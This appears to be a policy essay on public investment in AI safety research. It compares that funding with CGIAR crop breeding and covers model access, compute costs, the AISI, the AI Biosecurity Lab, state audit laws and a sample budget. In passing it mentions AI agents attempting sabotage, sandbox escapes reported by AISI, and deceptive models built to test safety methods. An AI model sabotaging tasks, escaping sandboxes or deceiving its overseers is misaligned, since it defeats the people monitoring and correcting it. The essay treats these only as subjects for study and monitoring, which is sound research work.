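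Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outside access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that such access could let adversaries steal a model, tamper with it or turn it into a weapon. These risks are good reasons to require secure rooms and vetted staff, but weaker reasons to let the company under test decide who gets access. For now, companies largely make that decision. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, describes the access that several developers give before release as voluntary.

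Governments may attach conditions of their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that official evaluators have moved from "safety" towards "security", and that the United States has begun to control who can use some models. A security agency will probably put more effort into testing whether models can help with weapons than into finding faults that mainly hurt ordinary users.

### Which work needs the largest computers?

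CGIAR could breed wheat as well as any company despite its much smaller budget, but an AI laboratory with a small budget cannot train a model to match the best ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a European public laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That would be about ten times as ambitious as the European Union's existing programme. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares such costs with those of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which no single university could afford. A LessWrong post, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, predicts that even a well-funded public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless companies paused.

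Most safety research does not require training such a model, however. The table gives a rough division.

| Work | What it needs most | Can outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model with a new safety method from the start | The largest computers | Only with a developer |
| Searching a company's records for dangerous incidents | The records, then a lot of computing | Only with that company |
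| Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities | Permission, and enough computing to run the model | If the developer agrees |
| Studying how a model works inside | The numbers that make up the model | Yes, on models that anyone can download |
| Making a deceptive model to try safety methods on | A model that researchers can retrain | Yes, on downloadable models |
| Proving mathematically that a design is safe | Mathematicians | Yes |

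A small public budget can achieve a lot for the rows in the lower half of the table. But the best downloadable models lag behind private ones, by four to seven months at hacking in AISI's comparison. A method that works on an older model may fail on a newer one, much as seed bred for one country's pests may fail in another. For example, a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning becomes less useful as newer models need to write less of it down. Outsiders can develop a method on an older model, but they need a developer's help to check it on the newest one.

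### How long does a result stay useful?

Crop breeding produced its benefits over decades, whereas AI safety research can help within months. A funder therefore soon learns whether a safety project worked and can stop paying for a bad idea.

The same speed makes results go out of date. Suppose a monitoring method takes 18 months to develop, and models change so much that it stops working 24 months after the work began. It is useful for six months. If the researchers finished in 12 months, its useful life would double. When a wheat variety is late, farmers miss its benefits for some harvests, but a late safety method may be useless.

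FSLC urges donors to replace short projects in farm research with long-term investment. In AI safety, this advice suits institutions better than research topics. A funder could guarantee a testing team's salaries for ten years and let the team change its subject every year. The team's skills, testing software and records of how earlier models behaved would outlast any one model. They are the closest equivalent in AI safety to a gene bank, because nobody can say in advance which part will matter.

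### Four developers or millions of farmers

Farmers decide individually whether to plant a new variety, so breeders need seed growers, traders and years of demonstrations to reach them. A safety method needs only a few companies to adopt it, and each can apply it to all its users at once. Public researchers can also ask those companies what would persuade them to adopt a method.

But a few refusals can do more damage in AI than in farming. If three-quarters of farmers plant a better millet, society gets roughly three-quarters of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four leading AI developers. Three are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster. The fourth is careless, has a 2% chance, and is the least likely to adopt a new safety method. If the other three adopted one that removed all their risk, the total would fall only from about 2.3% to 2%.

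Blomquist and colleagues draw a related distinction between problems that one breakthrough can solve and problems in which everyone depends on the weakest participant. Crop breeding was mostly the first kind, since one good cross could serve many countries even if others did nothing. A proof that an AI design is safe would also be a breakthrough, but getting every developer to use that design would depend on the least willing of them.

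A refusal is also weaker evidence for a funder in AI safety than in crop breeding. Puerto's bean growers in Costa Rica bore the consequences of what they planted, so their reluctance to buy the scientists' choice was good evidence that it did not suit them. When a developer turns down a safety method, most of the people who bear the risk work elsewhere, so the refusal may show only that the method is expensive or slows the product. For the same reason, a public researcher should be wary of designing methods purely to please developers, although a method can protect people only if developers use it.

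In nutritional breeding, farmers accept extra zinc when it comes in a wheat they already want. Human feedback spread among AI developers for a similar reason. Methods that only add cost are harder to spread. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the real shortage is of enforcement, and that a research centre with no power over companies would not change their incentives. That is probably about right for costly methods but too pessimistic about cheap ones.

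### How might companies respond?

A safety method that helps sell a product may also speed up the development of more dangerous ones. If people trust a chatbot, its maker earns more and can train a stronger model sooner. Safety research can also contribute directly to making models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, which could help engineers both oversee a model and build a more capable one. They call this the "safety-capability paradox".

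An invented example shows when a safety method that speeds up release does more harm than good. Suppose a risky new generation of models is due in 2028, and good protections will be ready in 2030. Each year in between carries a 1% chance of disaster, or 2% in total. A new safety method cuts the yearly risk by a quarter but helps the developer release the models three months early. The total risk is then 2.25 years at 0.75%, or about 1.7%, so the method still helps. If it brought the release forward by a full year, the total would be 2.25%, which is higher than without the method.

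People who doubt the danger can reply that competition affects release dates far more than safety research does, so the acceleration is likely to be small. Some protections also need capable AI, for instance to supervise work that people cannot check. If the research were held back, companies would still release models, but with weaker safeguards. People who take the danger seriously can point to how much human feedback helped sell chatbots. Both arguments are sound, and how much weight to give each depends on the project.

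Blomquist and colleagues usefully distinguish between safety work that they think outsiders can separate from advances in capability, such as tests, incident plans, tools that detect harmful content, and ways to shut a system down, and work that is hard to separate, such as research on making models more reliable. Developers already pay for reliability research because it sells, so a funder who leaves it to them will also avoid much of the acceleration in capabilities. Interpretability is an awkward exception because it may speed up development, but companies spend less on it than its importance suggests they should.

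Crop research had harmful side effects too. Short wheat encouraged farmers to use more fertiliser, which polluted rivers. But better millet did not make famine more likely, so CGIAR's donors never had to ask whether their grants were hastening the disaster they were meant to prevent.

Companies might also respond by spending less on safety. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that an international safety project could weaken leading developers' incentive to do their own research, and could spread technology with dangerous uses. It suggests offering the companies' safety researchers joint posts or advisory roles. The crop record supports this suggestion only in part. ICRISAT's work with Indian seed companies led them to invest in millet, but the centre also cut its research on seed that farmers could replant. Joint posts could give a safety project better information,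 but they could also shift its research towards what developers prefer.

A published method that each developer must adapt to its own models is like a public parent line, which companies still had to do their own work on. A public certificate that a model is safe is closer to a finished variety, and a developer that can rely on such a certificate may do less testing of its own.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

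In a statement agreed in Venice in 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a global public good, meaning one that benefits people everywhere, whoever paid for it. Gardels gives the text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted governments, charities and companies to set up independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. By comparison, CGIAR's whole budget is about a ninth of what companies spend on crop research.

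Blomquist and colleagues partly agree that AI safety is a public good. A lower chance of a worldwide disaster fits the definition well, because nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Published knowledge about safety also fits. But the computers, specialists and models that researchers need are scarce, and whoever has them can deny others access. A government may also keep a safety method secret for fear that a rival will use it to build stronger AI.

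The paper reports several objections, some of them from earlier arguments over climate change and Covid-19 vaccines:

- If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create the risk may feel less responsible for it.
- Treating the problem as a gap in the market can reduce the state to filling that gap, and can draw attention away from who holds power over the technology.
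- Poor countries may see safety rules as a way for rich ones to slow them down, as some saw limits on carbon emissions.
- Companies may invest less in safety if others expect them to give the results away.

The objection about responsibility is the most serious for anyone who uses CGIAR as a model. No company caused the low yields of African millet, so public money for millet research relieved nobody of a duty. But AI developers create the risks that safety research tries to reduce. Using public money for research that a developer ought to do is closer to cleaning up a factory's waste for it. The objection is weaker for research that compares companies or that no single company could be expected to do.

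The label also suggests that countries have to pool their money, as they did for CGIAR. For AI safety, one rich country may gain enough to justify the cost. The latest addition to AISI's budget was £120 million. A government that would lose £200 billion in an AI disaster would, on average, recover that money if it cut the chance of disaster by 0.06 percentage points. Blomquist and colleagues note that a large state can provide a global good for selfish reasons, although rivalry between such states can undo some of the benefit. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. This is less of a problem than the lack of CGIAR would have been for poor farmers, but it leaves countries without their own safety institutes dependent on what others choose to share.

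### When AI does the research

AI is also speeding up crop breeding. CGIAR is working with Google on a model that would assess plants from phone and drone pictures, which could spare breeders a lot of slow measuring, but they would still have to wait for the plants to grow. Most AI safety experiments run on computers, so AI that designs and runs them could shorten the work far more. Resolution, the largest recipient of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money, already plans to work this way. A small public team would gain a great deal because it doesn't have enough people to test all its ideas.

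Developers would gain too, and usually sooner. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research and lasts six months, and outsiders always use models one generation old. Outsiders would then work at half the developers' speed, even before counting their smaller staff and fewer computers. They would fall to a quarter of the speed if developers kept each model to themselves for another six months, or if the delay stayed at six months but generations shortened to three. Automation therefore probably both shortens the lags and widens the gap, unless outsiders get the newest models at about the same time as the developers' own researchers.

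Outsiders would also be using one company's AI to check AI models, possibly that company's own. Anthropic did this when it used Claude to review millions of its own test records for break-ins. A model that misjudged its own behaviour could miss the same faults every time, so an evaluator would want people, or models from several companies, to check a sample. Public bodies may also be slow to adopt these tools. CGIAR's *AI won't transform agricultural research* finds that researchers hold back from using AI when they do not know what their institutions allow.

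### Where crop research is a fair guide

The crop record is a fair guide to an AI safety project when most of these conditions hold:

- Researchers can get the models they need without a developer's permission, or have a legal right to them.
- Companies could earn little from the result and are unlikely to need it soon for their own products.
- The result, or the skills behind it, will last longer than the work takes.
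- Developers can adopt the result cheaply, or somebody can oblige them to.
- The project reduces danger by more than it speeds up the arrival of riskier models.

Experiments with deceptive models meet most of these conditions, since anyone can retrain a downloadable model, no customer will buy the result, and the lessons may outlast the model. Mathematical work on safe designs also meets most of them, but a finished design could be expensive to adopt. Testing unreleased models does not meet the condition on access, even if it is neglected and useful.

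For testing the safety of AI models, seed law is a closer precedent than CGIAR. The European Union's variety tests are compulsory, so they do not depend on a seed company's goodwill. But breeders have long known how to measure the traits being tested, and nobody can yet measure the safety of an AI model nearly as well. A legal right to test AI models would therefore not by itself produce a reliable verdict.

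## What forms could public investment in AI safety take?

No American state yet gives outsiders a clear right to test an unreleased AI model, but Illinois will soon require the largest developers to give independent auditors access. A government can also fund research directly, alone or with other countries. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What it buys | Who controls the work | How it gets models | How it could fail |
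|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to universities and non-profits | Many separate projects | The funder picks projects and researchers run them | Mostly models that anyone can download | Developers never use the results |
| Government laboratory | Permanent staff and their skills | A government department | Agreements with developers | Developers refuse access |
| Network of national institutes | Shared methods | Each member government | Each institute makes its own arrangements | Members agree only on the easy questions |
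| Single international laboratory | More computing than one country would pay for | All the member states | It trains its own, or developers lend theirs | High cost, delay and disputes between members |
| Prize or purchase promise | A result the funder can describe in advance | Entrants choose their own methods | Entrants make their own arrangements | Nobody enters, or the winner only works in the test |
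| Law requiring tests or audits | Regular checks that developers pay for | Lawmakers set the duties and developers hire the auditor | A legal right to documents, and perhaps to the model | Auditors check only paperwork |

### Grants and permanent teams

Grants spread money over many ideas. AISI's grant fund, the Alignment Project, grew from £15 million to £27 million. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to Granted AI, a website about research funding. It made 60 awards, so about one application in 13 succeeded. More money could therefore pay for more research, although nobody outside the fund knows how many of the rejected projects were worth funding.

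Researchers can do much of this work on downloadable models, so a grant programme does not need a developer's permission, though it may still depend on developers for money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the fund's supporters, alongside charities and Canadian and Australian public bodies. The fund could probably survive losing one of its many donors, but a project that embarrassed several of them would be a greater risk to it.

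A permanent team can respond much faster than a new project. By May 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have received Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings six days after the company announced the model. A university group that had to apply for a grant, hire staff and agree security rules would have taken months. But even a permanent government laboratory depends on companies for access to their newest models, and Anthropic withheld a later model from AISI in September.

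### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab relies on AI companies for supplies as well as permission. It will protect people against one danger that AI could make worse, but its first tasks do not include making AI models safer.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the contributions:

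- The government will provide £100 million.
- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

Up to two-thirds of the £300 million will therefore come from two companies, none of it in cash. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the announcement did not specify a director, site, start date or period for the public money.

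Credits are less useful than cash because the laboratory can spend them only with the company that gave them. If a third company released a much better model for designing vaccines, the laboratory would have to pay for it out of the £100 million that also has to cover scientists and equipment. The supplier also sets its own prices, so if it doubled the price of a model, the remaining credits would buy half as much work. And once the laboratory has built its methods around one company's model, it may have to keep buying that model when the credits run out.

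How much this matters depends on what the laboratory does. If it uses Anthropic's model to design a vaccine that doesn't work, clinical trials will reveal the failure no matter who supplied the model. The dependence would matter much more if the laboratory had to judge whether the same model helps people make biological weapons. The laboratory's announced mission includes biological risks created by advances in AI, and it will advise the British medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines, so some of its advice could affect its suppliers' business.

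The plan includes some protection. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract charitable money. Two suppliers make the laboratory less dependent on either one, and Google DeepMind may offer a third set of models. But the announcement does not cover what would happen if a company withdrew. Better terms would fix the amount of computing instead of its price, require long notice before a company could withdraw, and guarantee the laboratory's right to publish. Paying outright would be safer still, but £100 million would not buy everything the companies have offered.

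Crop research suggests that public institutes can come to depend on companies before receiving any money from them. ICRISAT moved towards breeding what seed companies wanted some years before those companies paid it fees.

The chipmaker Nvidia has also pledged $250 million worth of computing to British AI safety research, Stan reports. Nvidia has less reason than a developer to want any particular model to be judged favorably. But it sells chips to many developers, so it would lose sales if research persuaded governments to slow the whole industry.

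### A network of institutes

Countries can share the work of evaluating AI instead of each inventing its own tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

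The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now focus on the science of measurement. In February 2026 they published points of agreement and open questions about evaluation. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. Its most useful advice is that evaluators should always mark in the same way, but vary their instructions to the model according to what they want to learn. Suppose institutes in two countries give one model the same 200 chemistry questions, and it scores 55% in the first and 70% in the second. If the institutes marked the answers differently, nobody can compare the scores. If they marked them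 the same way but the second institute spent a week improving its instructions, 70% is the better estimate of what the model can do, and 55% may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

The guide does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. Some of these kinds of test have recently produced the most worrying results, such as the sandbox escapes that AISI reported in December. NAAIMES sensibly began with automated evaluations because new evaluators are likely to run them first, and it plans to cover agents next. Still, the guide took 20 months from the founding of the network.

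Joining the network does not appear to give an institute access to models. If AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive Mythos, the eight other non-American members did not receive it. Institutes with access could share their findings, but some details are dangerous to spread. Canada's institute recommends sharing methods but withholding information such as data on chemical weapons. The members' interests also differ. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing body, promises to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

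In CGIAR's crop trials, the national programmes shared their results as well as guidance. In an AI equivalent, each institute would run the others' tests on whatever models it could get, and the institutes would pool the scores. This would cost little and could reveal problems that appear in Korean or Swahili but not in English.

### One international laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would have several countries fund one large public laboratory, which in some versions would train frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate includes 200,000 chips. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $6 billion, about 37 times the £120 million that Britain recently added to AISI's budget.

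In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and co-authors proposed a narrower effort, an AI Safety Project that would gather leading researchers to work only on safety, with plenty of computing and access to companies' advanced models. Using existing models avoids most of the cost of training, but brings back the problem of access. Companies might fear that a model would leak to rivals through a laboratory with staff from many countries. Ho and co-authors also warn that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

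Crop research needed many sites because pests and climates differ from place to place, as Embrapa's record in Brazil showed. An AI model works much the same in Nairobi as in London, apart from differences in language and use, so concentrating AI safety research in one place would lose much less. The stronger objection to a single laboratory is that it may back only one set of ideas. It would also have to keep its members' trust. CGIAR's experience with earmarked money shows how easily donors take back control of a shared budget.

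A shared laboratory for safety experiments on downloadable models would be much easier to start. It would not need any company's permission, and members could add access to private models later if developers agreed.

### Prizes and purchase promises

A funder can also pay only after a result is achieved. AgResults, an agricultural contest scheme, did well in Nigeria by paying companies to spread an existing invention. An AI safety prize would more often have to pay for something new, so the funder would need to describe the result precisely enough for a judge to recognise it.

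A funder could, for example, offer a prize for a monitor that catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage and wrongly flags no more than one honest task in 1,000. The judges would have to keep the test cases secret, because entrants could otherwise build a monitor that recognises those cases and little else. They would also have to test it on new models, since a method that wins in 2027 could fail in 2028. The funder could reduce that risk by paying the prize in yearly instalments for as long as the method kept passing.

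Prizes suit tools with a measurable job. A prize for a model that never deceives people would be much harder to design, because nobody knows how to check that. Prizes might therefore draw effort away from problems that judges cannot score.

A government could support AI safety by promising to buy safety products. Sovereign AI, a British government programme for AI companies, offers up to £100 million to buy new AI technology that meets public needs. It is not specific to safety, but a similar scheme could promise to buy tools to monitor the AI agents that government departments use. This would give companies some of the income they cannot get from selling safety to other customers. It would work best for faults that affect the departments themselves and would do less to prevent rare disasters elsewhere.

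### Laws that make developers pay for checks

Three states require large developers to disclose how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, which the laws define as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

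| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with the final version in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
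| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York rely on developers' disclosures instead of an audit. Developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, and, when they release a model, summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), forbids materially false statements about these risks, as does New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also requires large developers to file ownership details and pay for the office that enforces the law.

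New York's original RAISE Act went further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but lawmakers replaced that text with a version closer to California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

Illinois restored the idea a few months later, with votes of 52–5 in its Senate and 110–0 in its House. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the size threshold if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. The text that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets these rules:

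1. The auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
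3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failures, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

These audits check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including whether it follows its own plan, but they do not directly check whether its models are safe. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if a model succeeds at 20% of its dangerous tasks, and another sets the limit at 60%. If both release a model that scores 40%, the auditor would fault the company with the stricter limit and pass the other. The public could still compare the two plans, which has some value, but few readers could tell which limit was right.

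The developer also chooses the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor next year. Timing is another weakness, because a company that releases a model every six months would release two between audits. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

Even so, auditors may see evidence that outsiders now see only at a company's invitation. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that reports could show regulators where to look and become evidence in court. That gives developers a reason to fix problems first, but also to write less down. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so the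 audit rule may face a political fight before the first audits begin.

An audit law works better if good tests already exist. Companies now have a reason to hire auditors, but a single auditor has little reason to spend money on methods that its rivals could copy. Public grants and institutes could develop those methods and train people to use them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the same issue about the main AI companies' own promises to admit outside evaluators, who may not learn anything useful even with access.

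### Dividing £100 million

Suppose a government has £100 million to spend over five years. It gives £40 million to grants and £45 million to a permanent evaluation team, and sets aside £15 million for a prize. The grant size is the most that the Alignment Project's first awards could have averaged. All the other figures are assumptions, and they ignore inflation:

- Each grant costs £450,000, and administration takes a tenth of the grant budget. One project in ten produces a method that developers adopt.
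- Each member of the evaluation team costs £250,000 a year, including overheads, and the team spends £2 million a year on computing. Four people manage it and the rest test models in groups of four. A test takes one group 12 weeks, and the working year has 48 weeks.
- The prize goes to the first monitor that passes a secret test, and has a 40% chance of finding a winner.

| | Grants | Evaluation team | Prize |
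|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £40 million | £45 million | £15 million |
| What it pays for | 80 projects | 28 people | One monitor |
| Result if the assumptions hold | 8 adopted methods | 120 tests in five years | A 40% chance of a monitor |
| Result if things go badly | 4 adopted methods, if only one project in 20 succeeds | 60 tests before release, if developers refuse half the requests | No monitor, and £15 million left over |

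On these assumptions, grants cost £5 million for each method that developers adopt, and the prize costs £15 million, paid only if it succeeds. Grants would be cheaper unless fewer than one project in 30 succeeded. The prize makes sense only if the government needs that particular monitor and the grants are unlikely to produce it.

The prize also ties up £15 million that could hire 12 more testers, who would run 60 more tests over the five years. If nobody wins, the money could fund the original team for another 20 months, so the government should decide in advance where an unclaimed prize will go.

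The team gets the largest share because the other two parts rely on it to judge the prize and to check whether the grant-funded methods still work on the newest models. If a budget of £10 million were divided in the same way, the team would get £900,000 a year, which would not even cover its computing. A government with only £10 million to spend would do better to put it all into grants, or to pay for a few posts in another country's institute.

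### Slow, short of staff and too close to companies?

Public bodies have a mixed record on speed so far. AISI published its findings on Mythos in six days, while NAAIMES took 20 months to produce a guide to the simplest kind of evaluation. The difference probably has less to do with public money than with how many governments have to agree. A single team with its own budget and standing permission to hire can work quickly and share its methods with other countries afterwards.

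Staff losses are harder to prevent, because developers can pay far more. If a quarter of the 28-person team left each year and each post stayed empty for six months, the team would lose an eighth of its working time. Spending a fifth more on each post to raise salaries would shrink the team to 23 people on the same budget, which would lose more working time than the empty posts even if nobody left. Higher pay is therefore worthwhile only if experienced evaluators do much better work than new ones, which is quite likely for hard jobs such as testing agents. A government could raise pay for those jobs alone.

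The public can still benefit when its researchers move to industry, as it did when ICRISAT scientists joined Indian seed companies. A former evaluator may improve a developer's own tests. But unlike breeders who joined seed companies, evaluators who join a developer may have their work judged by former colleagues. Evaluators who hope for a job at a developer may also go easy on it, so a testing body needs rules on how soon its staff can join a company whose models they have tested.

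The worry about jobs is part of a wider worry about what economists call capture, when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. AI companies can offer evaluators jobs, money and early access to models, and can threaten to withdraw all three. Governments can also push evaluators towards their own aims, such as helping national companies sell abroad.

The most practical protection is to keep the body that evaluates a developer separate from any body that benefits from it. Illinois bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, and a public institute that held £100 million of a company's credits might struggle to meet that standard. Governments could apply the same rule to their own testers and publish the name of any developer that refuses a test. They could also fund evaluators outside government, who can dispute the government's findings. These measures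 would not remove the pressure on a public evaluator, but a developer that reviews its own models faces the same pressure with fewer safeguards.
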